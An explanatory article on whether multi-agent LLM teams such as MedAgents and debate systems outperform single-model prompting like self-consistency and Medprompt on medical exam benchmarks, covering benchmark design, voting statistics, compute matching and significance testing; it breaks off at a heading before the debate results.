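# Do teams of AI agents answer medical questions better than one model? The benchmark evidence

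## Medical exam benchmarks, single-model baselines and how to compare them

A multi-agent framework for medical question answering is a fixed procedure in which several agents write answers to a medical question, exchange them and settle on one. Each agent is a language model whose prompt assigns it a role, such as cardiologist or moderator. Researchers have built such frameworks since late 2023 and test them mostly on multiple-choice exam questions, because those come with an answer key. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported that a team of this kind outscored the same model working alone. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) retested several schemes in which agents debate and found that they did not reliably beat a plain vote over one model's repeated answers. Other retests have often failed to find the gain too.

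Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which questions the researchers used, how many they used, how hard they tried to get good answers from the single model, and how much computation the single model and the team each got.

### The question sets

Nearly every paper in this field uses MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected it from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part has 12,723 questions, and they set aside 1,273 of these at random for testing. Most of the US questions describe a patient in a long paragraph, then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism.

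One of their examples concerns a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He had unprotected sex once on a recent trip and has no rash or lesions. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but a urine culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia. To reach it, a model has to pick out the urine findings from many irrelevant details (an insulin pump, a mother with arthritis) and connect them to a textbook fact about how chlamydia presents in men.

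MedQA's US questions come in four-option and five-option versions. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each question to stay within fair use of copyrighted exams, but a five-option version is also in use. Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 20% with five. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Flan-PaLM, a Google model, scored 67.6% with four options and 62.0% with five. Comparing a team's four-option score with a baseline's five-option score therefore gives the team an unearned advantage of more than five points.

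PubMedQA tests reading more than recall. In *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took research articles whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract and asked for an answer of yes, no or maybe. One item asks whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The abstract gives rates of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the answer is yes. The test set has 500 questions. Answering yes every time would score about 55%, and a single human annotator scored 78.0%, which makes differences among scores near 80% hard to interpret. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, thought that most of the remaining failures of strong models came from errors in the labels. A variant called PubMedQA\*, used for example in *SEMA-RAG* (2026),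 withholds the abstract, so the system has to find evidence itself. Because this is a different task, its scores are not comparable with those on the original.

MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, and its questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 words. It has 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects, taken from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. A typical one asks which ultrasound finding is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. A panel of specialists would probably have little to discuss here, since the answer depends on whether the base model (the language model that a prompting scheme or team is built on) has learned the fact. The development set has 4,183 questions and the test set 6,150. Published scores, including Flan-PaLM's, are often for the development set.

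The last commonly used benchmark is MMLU, a general collection of exam questions from 57 fields. Medical papers use six of them: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. These six have 1,089 test questions in total, but medical genetics has only 100, so one question changes its score by a full percentage point. Some of the questions also aren't medicine in a clinician's sense, such as a sample question from college medicine that asks what determines success in sport.

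All of this material has been on the web for years. When Singhal and colleagues searched the training text behind their 2023 model, Med-PaLM 2, they found long matching passages for 0.9% of MedQA questions and 48% of medical genetics questions. The model did significantly better on the matching questions only in MedMCQA, by 4.6 points. A team and a single model built on the same base model share whatever it has memorized, so overlap need not favour either, but it does push both scores towards the maximum. The best method of 2020 scored 36.7% on MedQA. Martinez (2026) notes in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* that recent frontier models exceed 90%, so a team built on such a model has less than ten points left to gain.

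### Single-model baselines, from cheapest to dearest

Zero-shot prompting takes the least compute. The prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction, and the model returns a letter. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved questions before the new one, which makes the input longer but still takes only one call to the model. In 2022, Singhal and colleagues chose their examples with a panel of clinicians, using five for MedQA and three for PubMedQA, where the abstracts take up space in the prompt.

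Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has the model write out its reasoning before answering. A zero-shot CoT prompt adds an instruction to think step by step, while a few-shot CoT prompt includes solved examples with written explanations. The extra computation comes from the output, which grows from a single letter to a paragraph or more.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency (SC), which samples many responses to the same prompt, with some randomness, and keeps the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the score of PaLM, Flan-PaLM's predecessor, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. SC needs a fixed set of possible answers, which multiple-choice exams have. Medical papers use fewer samples, with 11 in both papers from Singhal's group and five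 in MedAgents.

When every sample includes a chain of thought, the method is called CoT-SC, and most results published as self-consistency are of this type. Sampling only the answer letter takes less compute but adds little, because with enough samples the vote settles on the letter the model gives the highest probability, and a single call with the randomness switched off returns the same letter. When the reasoning is sampled too, the vote can reach a different answer from that single call.

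Ensemble refinement, which Singhal and colleagues introduced with Med-PaLM 2, adds a second stage. The model first writes 11 explanations with answers. It then reads the question again with all 11 and writes a refined explanation and answer. It does this 33 times, and a vote over the 33 refined answers determines the final one. This takes 44 calls per question, and 33 of them have a very long input. The procedure is already close to a team discussion, except that there are no assigned roles and the model reads only its own drafts.

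The two papers from Singhal's group allow a comparison of most of these methods on the same base models (percent correct, four-option MedQA):

| Method | Calls per question | Flan-PaLM, MedQA | Flan-PaLM, PubMedQA | Med-PaLM 2, MedQA | Med-PaLM 2, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 1 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| Few-shot CoT | 1 | 60.3 | 77.2 | – | – |
| CoT-SC | 11 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 83.7 | 74.0 |
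| Ensemble refinement | 44 | – | – | 85.4 | 75.0 |

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting alone did not improve Flan-PaLM's score on MedQA, but majority voting over several chains of thought (CoT-SC) added 7.3 points. A framework that beats plain CoT may therefore have beaten a weak baseline. Ensemble refinement beat CoT-SC by 1.7 points on MedQA but used four times as many calls. The ranking reversed on PubMedQA, where every method that used more compute scored below a single few-shot call.

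With repeated sampling, the size of the majority also gives some indication of how far to trust the answer. When Singhal and colleagues took 41 samples per question from Flan-PaLM and withheld the 45% of MedQA answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%.

### What a majority vote can add

The argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Take a yes-or-no question and five voters who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right. Three particular voters are right and the other two wrong with probability 0.7³ × 0.3², and there are ten ways to pick the three; the other terms work the same way:

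10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five voters who are each right 70% of the time are therefore right about 84% of the time as a group. Three would be right 78% of the time, and eleven 92%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies this model to panels of AI advisers and counts self-consistency as one such panel.

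Samples from one model gain less than that. The 70% in the calculation is the chance of answering a given question correctly, whereas a benchmark score is an average over questions, and Sasahara and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Suppose a model averages 70% because it is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the other half. Five votes raise the easy half to 99% and leave the hard half at 50%, for a total of 75%. If the model instead always gets the same seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong, voting changes nothing. In both cases the samples' errors are correlated across the test, because a gap in the model's knowledge that makes one sample wrong tends to make the others wrong too.

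Voting can even lower accuracy. On a yes-or-no question where each sample is right only 30% of the time, the majority of five is right 16% of the time. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports that more calls help on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones, so total accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Voting is somewhat less harmful with four options, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single rival and the wrong votes may be split, unless one wrong option attracts most of them.

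Flan-PaLM's single chain-of-thought answers were right 60.3% of the time on MedQA. Eleven independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority at least 76% of the time. The actual vote over 11 samples was right 67.6% of the time, so it achieved a little under half of the gain expected from independent voters.

Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and converted the correlation of their errors into a number of effective votes:

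effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With nine models and a measured correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes, and adding more models at that correlation would never raise the total past about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, while its best single member scored 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have scored roughly 94%. Across three datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent voters would have scored. Kohli's items were not medical, and human annotators disagree on many of them, so the exact figures may not carry over to exams. The mechanism does not depend on the subject, though. In the model used in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), errors that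 fall on the same cases leave some error in the vote however large the committee gets.

Voting can still help when the voters' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers built on one model with different inputs. They agreed heavily, but between 24% and 30% of each one's errors were its own, and their majority vote scored 87.7%, higher than any of the three. A researcher who casts one agent as a cardiologist and another as a radiologist likewise hopes that different prompts will lead to different mistakes. If the agents read each other's answers before voting, their votes are no longer independent, which reduces the benefit of voting. But discussion also lets an agent with a sound argument win over a mistaken majority, which can't happen when agents only vote. Most of the dispute over agent teams is about whether the second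 effect outweighs the first, which is an empirical question.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The agent team and the single model must use the same base model, because the choice of base model affects scores more than most methods built on top of it. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues listed MedQA scores of 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 81.4% for its successor, GPT-4.

The examples in the prompt should also match. Medprompt, a 2023 single-model method, combines chosen examples, chain of thought and a vote over shuffled answer options. Smit and colleagues removed the component that looks up similar solved questions in a training set, because the rival methods had no training set to draw on. Access to tools should match too, because if the agents can search the medical literature and the single model cannot, a gain may be due to the search.

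Prompt tuning is harder to equalize and easy to overlook. Med-PaLM 2 scored 74.0% on PubMedQA with CoT-SC. After Singhal and colleagues tried other prompts on the development set, the same model scored 81.8% with the same number of samples. That gain of nearly eight points required no new method, and an untuned baseline can easily miss out on that much.

A comparison is compute-matched when both methods get the same compute budget, but the three common ways to count that budget give different results. For a question of 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and answers of 300 tokens each, self-consistency with five samples uses five calls, 1,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. If three agents each answer the question, then reread it with all three answers and answer again, they use six calls, 3,900 input tokens and 1,800 output tokens.

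| Way of counting | Five-sample SC | Three agents, two rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Tokens, read and written | 2,500 | 5,700 | 2.3 |
| Money, if a written token costs four times a read one | 7,000 units | 11,100 units | 1.6 |

Counting calls understates how much computation a debate uses, because it ignores the text the agents have to read, and the error grows as discussions get longer. Counting tokens gives a closer estimate, at least when the systems compared use the same base model. Dollar cost is what a hospital would care about and the only one of the three measures that can compare a small model with a large one, but prices change from month to month. Smit and colleagues plotted accuracy against dollars per question and against time, and also showed the number of calls, so readers can choose a measure. Time matters separately because five samples can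 run in parallel, whereas a second round of debate has to wait for the first. In Martinez's study, four specialist agents with a checking procedure took 833 minutes to answer 250 questions on one graphics card, and a single agent took 116.

### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a perfectly fair comparison can mislead if it rests on too few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a method answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

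√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one with 95% confidence. At 80% accuracy that margin is about 11 points either way for 50 questions, 5.5 for 200, 4.5 for 300 and 2.2 for the full MedQA test set of 1,273. Many teams test on a sample to save money; Tang and colleagues drew 300 questions from each dataset.

If two scores are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on their difference is wider than the margin on either score, because both are uncertain. Two methods that score near 80% on 300 questions each would then have to differ by more than 6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Martinez's full system scored 59.2% on those 250 questions and the single agent scored 54.4%. That gap of 4.8 points, or 12 questions, is within the unpaired margin of almost 9 points.

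But the two scores usually are related, since both methods answered the same questions, and a paired test makes use of that. Suppose a single model gets 240 of 300 questions right (80%) and a team gets 252 (84%), as follows:

| | Single model right | Single model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Team right** | 234 | 18 |
| **Team wrong** | 6 | 42 |

If the two scores are treated as independent, the team's 4-point lead has a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the team might well be worse. The paired test uses the difference on each question, which is +1 in 18 cases, −1 in 6 and zero in the other 276. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n. The margin shrinks to 3.2 points because the 276 questions on which both methods scored the same, whether easy or hard, no longer add noise. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points in the team's favour.

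How much the pairing helps depends on how often only one of the two methods is right. If the team alone had been right on 42 questions and the single model alone on 30, the totals would still be 252 and 240, but the margin of error would be 5.5 points and the gain would not be distinguishable from chance. Readers therefore can't run the test from the two totals alone, so a paper that reports results for each question is more useful than one that reports only percentages.

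Miller also calculates that, under invented but reasonable assumptions, a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. The full MedQA test set has more than that. By the same formula, PubMedQA's 500 questions can detect a difference of about 4.2 points equally often, and a sample of 300 questions can detect one of about 5.4. These figures exclude run-to-run variation in a model's answers, which increases the smallest detectable difference. Averaging several runs per question reduces it again. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts it from 13.2 points to 7.5.

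## MedAgents and GPT-4 prompting in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The same month, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested it on medical exams with minimal help in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They had the model write only the letter of its answer. GPT-4 answered 78.9% of four-option MedQA questions correctly zero-shot and 81.4% with five solved examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8% and 53.6% for GPT-3.5. Each answer took one call and one output token, so these scores are a useful baseline for everything that researchers built on GPT-4 that year.

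In November 2023, two groups published methods for improving GPT-4's answers to medical questions. Tang and colleagues split the work among a team of agents, called MedAgents, and reported 83.7% on MedQA. A Microsoft group used a single model with a prompting method called Medprompt and reported 90.2%.

### How MedAgents answers a question

MedAgents imitates a hospital case conference, in which specialists from different departments discuss one patient. The same base model plays every specialist. For a MedQA question the procedure has five steps:

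1. Gathering experts takes two calls. One reads the question and names five fields of medicine that bear on it. The other reads the question with its answer options and names the two fields most useful for judging the options.
2. The separate analyses take seven calls. Each of the five question experts interprets the case and points out what seems most notable, without seeing what the others write. Each of the two option experts then reads the question, the options and all five analyses, and works out which options are plausible and which to rule out.
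3. The summary report takes one call. An agent in the role of a medical assistant condenses the seven analyses into key facts and an overall assessment.
4. The votes take at least seven calls. Each expert reads the report and answers yes or no to whether it matches the expert's opinion. An expert that votes no proposes a change, and another call rewrites the report to take in all the proposals. Then the experts vote again, until all of them approve or five rounds have passed.
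5. The final decision takes one call. An agent reads the question, the options and the finished report, and returns a letter.

In the voting step, the model has to say whether the report agrees with the opinion it gave earlier as an expert. Oddly, the prompt that Tang and colleagues print for this step contains the report and the name of the expert's field, but neither the question nor the analysis that gave the expert's opinion.

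One worked example in MedAgents concerns a 23-year-old student who has monthly spells of chest discomfort, breathlessness, shaking and sweating, and avoids leaving home for fear of having one in public. The task is to choose the best long-term drug. The cardiology and neurology agents favoured citalopram, an antidepressant, and the endocrinology agent discussed only that drug. The pulmonology agent preferred propranolol, which slows the heart, and the psychiatry agent wrote about quetiapine, an antipsychotic. The first report recommended citalopram and propranolol together, which is not one of the options. The cardiology and neurology agents voted against it, and the revised report recommended citalopram alone, which is the correct answer.

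Citalopram already had the most support among the five analyses, so a simple vote would have given the same answer without a report or consultation. The two other worked examples are similar. The summary blends two answers, and the revision returns to the one that most of the analyses favoured. Tang and colleagues offer these cases as evidence that the consultation corrects errors, but the errors it corrected here came from the summary.

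MedAgents makes 18 model calls per question if every expert approves the first report, or 16 if only five experts vote, as in the worked examples. The student's case, with five voters, two objections and a second round, would have taken 24. If all seven experts objected in every round, the total would be 86. The self-consistency baseline used five calls, and Tang and colleagues did not try a vote over 18 samples, so the comparison does not control for compute. They acknowledge that MedAgents costs more than a single prompt and report $1.41 per 100 questions and about 40 seconds per question. They do not name the base model behind these figures, and the price looks too low for about 18 calls per question to GPT-4 in 2023.

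### The scores and how large the lead is

With GPT-4 as the base model, Tang and colleagues reported the following (percent correct; the average covers MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six medical subjects of MMLU):

| Method | Calls | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 73.0 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 80.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 1 | 61.8 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 80.8 |
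| Zero-shot CoT-SC | 5 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 83.0 |
| Few-shot | 1 | 76.6 | 70.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Few-shot CoT | 1 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Few-shot CoT-SC | 5 | 82.9 | 73.1 | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| MedAgents | about 18 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 86.7 |

MedAgents uses no solved examples, so it is most comparable to other zero-shot methods, and it outscored them by a wide margin on MedQA. It beat zero-shot CoT-SC by 9.2 points, or about 28 of the 300 sampled questions. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 6.5 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

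Most of the lead disappears once the voting model also gets solved examples. Few-shot CoT-SC scored 82.9%, which is 0.8 points behind MedAgents, or two or three questions. Tang and colleagues ran MedAgents five times on 300 questions and it averaged 83.5%, so the score depends little on the luck of a single run. The choice of those 300 questions still adds an uncertainty of about four points either way. A paired test would reduce that uncertainty, but the published totals don't allow one. It is also unclear whether both methods answered the same 300 questions, because 82.9% of 300 is 248.7, which is not a whole number. Some of the scores may be averages or come from samples of a different size.

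MedAgents scored higher than few-shot CoT-SC on eight of nine datasets. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least eight by chance only about 4% of the time, so MedAgents may have a small real advantage. But nearly half of its average lead comes from the anatomy and medical genetics datasets, and its lead in medical genetics is three questions out of 100.

The choice of team size may also have inflated MedAgents' scores. Tang and colleagues varied the number of experts on each benchmark and used the best-performing sizes for the main results, which were five question experts and two option experts, or four and two on PubMedQA. They do not mention choosing these sizes on a separate set of questions, so they may have tuned the team to the test questions, and they did no similar tuning for the baselines. MedAgents' prompts also include exam advice that the baseline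 prompts lack, such as a warning that some options look right at first glance but are misleading.

With GPT-3.5 as the base model, the team's advantage is even smaller, with an average score of 72.1% against 71.6% for few-shot CoT-SC. On PubMedQA, the team scored 72.9%, below both zero-shot CoT-SC (75.7%) and a single zero-shot call (73.7%). Singhal's group had seen something similar with Google's models, whose PubMedQA scores fell when they used more computation.

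### Which steps produced the gain

Tang and colleagues also added the steps one at a time on MedQA. A single chain-of-thought answer scored 55.0%. The separate analyses raised this to 62.0%, the summary report to 65.0% and the consultation to 67.0%. The consultation most resembles a discussion among doctors and takes at least five to seven model calls, but it added only 2 points. That would be six questions if the sample had 300, or two if it had 100, as the round percentages suggest.

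In this test, CoT raised the score by 6 points over a direct answer, which scored 49.0%. In the main results for GPT-3.5, whose scores are in the same range, CoT lowered the MedQA score by 10 points, from 54.3% to 44.3%. Tang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The 7-point gain from the separate analyses is also hard to attribute to the experts' specialties. Adding the analyses raises the number of model calls from one to about ten, and repeated sampling helps even without roles. In the main results, voting over five samples raised GPT-3.5's score from 44.3% to 61.3%. Separating the two effects would require agents that differ only in their roles.

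In another experiment, using GPT-3.5 and 300 questions, Tang and colleagues replaced the mixed team with six agents from the same field, and the MedQA score fell from 64.1% to 59.2%. With four agents from one field, it was 55.9%. On MedMCQA, the drop from using a single field was smaller, from 59.3% to 58.1%. These results are the paper's best evidence that a variety of specialties matters, but the 4.9-point drop on MedQA is within the unpaired margin of error of almost 8 points. Five plain chain-of-thought samples with no roles also scored 61.3% on MedQA, slightly more than the six agents from one field. Perhaps limiting every agent to one specialty lowers accuracy, and mixing specialties mostly reverses that loss.

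Not every specialist helps the team, either. When Tang and colleagues removed the expert least relevant to the question, the score rose from 63.8% to 66.2% on MedQA and from 58.9% to 61.5% on MedMCQA. Removing the most relevant expert lowered it to 60.5% and 55.4%. It is plausible that dropping the least relevant expert helps, because the model had to name five fields whether or not the question involved that many. For a question about which membrane secretes the fluid around an embryo, it recruited a dermatologist. But the evidence is very thin. Someone had to judge relevance by hand, so the test used only 20 questions. Each question is therefore worth 5 points, and a change of 2.4 points can only come from averaging over several runs.

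Tang and colleagues read 40 of the agents' wrong answers on MedQA and MedMCQA. They attributed 77% to medical knowledge that the model lacked or failed to apply, and 8% to faulty reasoning. In one case, the agents wrongly treated a skin biopsy as the right test for cutaneous larva migrans, a rash caused by burrowing worms. Prompting the model to act as a dermatologist may help it recall something it would otherwise have missed, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, a limit that Tang and colleagues call a bottleneck.

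### Why chain of thought hurt GPT-4 here

In the main results, GPT-4 surprisingly scored only 61.8% on MedQA with zero-shot CoT, 11 points below its score when it answered directly. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination. They argue that a model lacking specialist knowledge invents facts when it has to write out its reasoning, and that role-playing helps it reason from accurate knowledge. Their example asks which large bone lies above the kneecap and below the ischium, the lower part of the hip bone. Answering directly, the model correctly chose the femur. With CoT, it first named the tibia as the likely answer, then denied that the femur lies below the ischium, and finally chose the tibia.

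Missing knowledge can lower a model's score, but the paper's own results don't fit it as the main cause. All of a model's samples share the same gaps in knowledge, so voting among them should help little, yet here it helped a great deal. If five independent voters are each right 61.8% of the time, a strict majority of them is right 71% of the time, and GPT-4's five-sample vote scored 74.5%. Voting helped even more in college biology, where GPT-4 scored 91.7% with few-shot prompting, 63.2% with few-shot CoT, and 93.0% with a vote over five few-shot CoT answers. If GPT-4 hadn't known a third of the biology material, voting would not have closed that gap.

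Random failures would produce this pattern, and the temperature setting may have caused them. Tang and colleagues ran every single-answer baseline at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words quite random, and the self-consistency samples at a lower 0.7. The model may also have sometimes given its answer in a form that the scoring program could not read. Either kind of failure can affect one sample and not the next, so a vote corrects it, as would a team of agents whose last call returns only an answer letter.

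Nori and colleagues did not find the same damage when they tested a two-stage prompt on a sample of the US medical licensing exam in March 2023. GPT-4 first reasoned step by step, then read its own reasoning and chose an answer. They found no benefit, and warned that results depend heavily on the wording of a chain-of-thought prompt.

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides the most damaging comparison for MedAgents. The study tested whether searching the medical literature helps a model, and its baseline without search was one zero-shot CoT answer at temperature 0. This baseline scored 84.0% on all 1,273 MedQA questions with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and 65.0% with GPT-3.5. MedAgents had scored 83.7% and 64.1% with the same two model families. A single call with no solved examples therefore did as well on MedQA as a team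 that needs about 18 calls, and it scored 22 points higher than Tang and colleagues' version of the same baseline.

MedAgents scored higher on the other exam sets. With GPT-4, it scored 74.8% on MedMCQA, compared with 69.9% for the single call in Xiong and colleagues' test, but MedAgents was tested on only 300 questions, so the gap is just within the margin of error. On the medical subjects of MMLU, MedAgents scored about 91% and the single call scored 89.4%. The PubMedQA scores aren't comparable because Xiong and colleagues withheld the abstracts.

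### Medprompt

Medprompt also uses GPT-4 unchanged, but it focuses on the examples in the prompt. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a preparation stage, run once, and an answering stage, run for each test question.

In the preparation stage, GPT-4 answers every question in the benchmark's training set and writes out its reasoning. The program stores the question, reasoning and answer only if the answer matches the key, on the assumption that reasoning which leads to a wrong answer can't be trusted. Some bad reasoning still gets through, because it sometimes leads to the right answer. A separate small model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

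To answer a test question, the program computes the question's embedding and finds the five stored questions with the closest embeddings. For a man with pain on urination, these would probably be other cases of urinary or sexually transmitted infection. The program puts the five questions in the prompt, with their reasoning and answers, and adds the new question. GPT-4 then reasons and answers five times, with the answer options reshuffled each time, and the program selects the most frequent answer.

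GPT-4 is known to somewhat favour certain positions in a list of options, whatever they contain. If the order never changed, that preference would push all five votes towards the same answer. Shuffling the options before each vote spreads the preference across different answers, so much of it cancels out. It also makes the five chains of reasoning differ more from one another.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the MedQA score as each part joins the method:

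| Prompting method | MedQA |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 |
| Random solved examples | 83.9 |
| Random examples with GPT-4's own reasoning | 87.3 |
| The most similar examples, with reasoning | 88.4 |
| The same, with a vote over five shuffled answers | 90.2 |

With 20 examples and 11 votes, the score rises to 90.6%. Nori and colleagues point out that each part's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the parts are added, so these steps are approximate. Even so, CoT made the largest single contribution, 3.4 points, on a benchmark where Tang and colleagues had found that it lowered scores.

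A smaller test in the Medprompt paper helps to explain this. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 two versions of a fixed five-example prompt, without voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinicians and 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself, which was longer and went in smaller steps. Tang and colleagues' few-shot CoT prompt, which had its own reasoning, had reached 73.3%. The strength of a CoT baseline evidently depends a great deal on how the researcher prepares it.

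To avoid tailoring Medprompt to the test questions, Nori and colleagues also set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and didn't look at it until they had finished designing the prompts. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest.

### Comparing the two methods

Medprompt's published score on MedQA is 6.5 points higher than that of MedAgents. Medprompt was tested on the full set of 1,273 questions and MedAgents on a sample of 300. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points, mostly because of the smaller MedAgents sample. Medprompt also scores higher on PubMedQA (82.0% to 76.8%) and MedMCQA (79.1% to 74.8%). It uses five calls per question, while MedAgents uses about 18. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls, because each Medprompt call includes five solved questions with explanations, and Medprompt also needs a one-time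 preparation stage with a call for every training question.

It is less certain that both methods used the same base model. Both papers call it GPT-4, but *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the Medprompt group, labels the Medprompt run GPT-4 Turbo, which was released in November 2023. The labels in that paper are not wholly reliable, because it also uses the name for a five-shot result from March, before GPT-4 Turbo existed. The zero-shot scores do suggest some difference in the model or the set-up: 81.7% in the Medprompt work, 78.9% in March and 73.0% in Tang and colleagues' test.

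MedAgents improved more over its own starting point than Medprompt did, by 10.7 points compared with 8.5, but this comparison favors MedAgents only if 73.0% is a fair measure of GPT-4 alone. The team's gain is 4.8 points when measured from the March score, and there is no gain when measured from Xiong and colleagues' single CoT answer. Neither 2023 paper ran the other's method, so a fairer test of MedAgents came only with later retests, including MedAgentBoard (2025).

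A better argument for Tang and colleagues' method is that MedAgents needs only the question, while Medprompt also needs a large stock of solved questions. On MedQA, these come from the same collection as the test questions and share their style and format. A clinic with an unusual case has no such stock, which is why Tang and colleagues chose the zero-shot setting. They also value the written analyses, which let a reader see how the agents reached their answer.

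Choosing examples by similarity instead of at random added only 1.1 points to Medprompt's score. A single call with five fixed examples already scored 86.9%, so five good worked examples provide most of the benefit of the whole stock. Xiong and colleagues reached 84.0% without any examples.

In Nori and colleagues' follow-up, o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain zero-shot prompt. Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered the score, but taking a majority vote across runs with the answer options shuffled still raised it on every benchmark they tested.

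## The first benchmark of debate on medical questions, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, the same month as the MedAgents and Medprompt papers, Smit and colleagues at the London AI company InstaDeep released a study comparing three debate methods with several single-model methods on the same medical questions, using the same base model. They first called it *Are we going MAD?*, where MAD stands for multi-agent debate, and in 2024 they added three non-medical tests. None of the debate methods was designed for medicine, and the study did not include MedAgents.

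### The debate systems and their rivals

The simplest of the three is Society of Minds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and wrote an updated one, and the exchange repeated for a fixed number of rounds. There was no judge, and no agent had a special role. In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other 595. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrected the rubies but not the emeralds and arrived at 560. After one more round, it reached the correct total of 595.

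With GPT-3.5, three agents and two rounds, this procedure scored 85% on grade-school maths, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single answer. The test had only 100 questions, so the lead over voting was four questions. On 100 questions from MMLU, debate scored 71.1% and a single answer 63.9%. Du and colleagues left out the majority vote there because they considered the responses hard to compare, which is an odd reason because MMLU is multiple-choice and its answers are easy to compare.

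Multi-Persona gives the agents opposing roles. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, wanted to stop a model from clinging to a wrong first answer. In the version that Smit's group ran, an "angel" answers the question step by step. A "devil", whose prompt begins "You disagree with my answer", then gives a different answer with reasons. A judge reads both and either picks a winner or calls another round, and when the rounds run out it has to choose. (Liang and colleagues used the names the other way round, but their second speaker was also the one told to disagree.)

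They tested it on ambiguous Chinese sentences and on 200 trick arithmetic questions. One of these asks for Alice's average speed if she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3. The right answer is 1.5, though 2 is tempting. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5 alone scored 26.0%, self-consistency scored 29.5% and the debate scored 37.0%.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ChatEval as originally a team of AI agents that grade the quality of a text. Smit and colleagues had the agents answer exam questions instead, in three modes. In the first, the agents speak in turn and see everything said so far. In the second, they all write at once in each round. The third works like the second, except that the agents receive a summary of each round before the next one.

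The benchmark compared debate with a single agent, self-consistency, ensemble refinement and the reduced Medprompt. Without its search for similar solved questions, Medprompt is little more than self-consistency with shuffled answer options, so two of these four methods are closely related.

### What the systems scored

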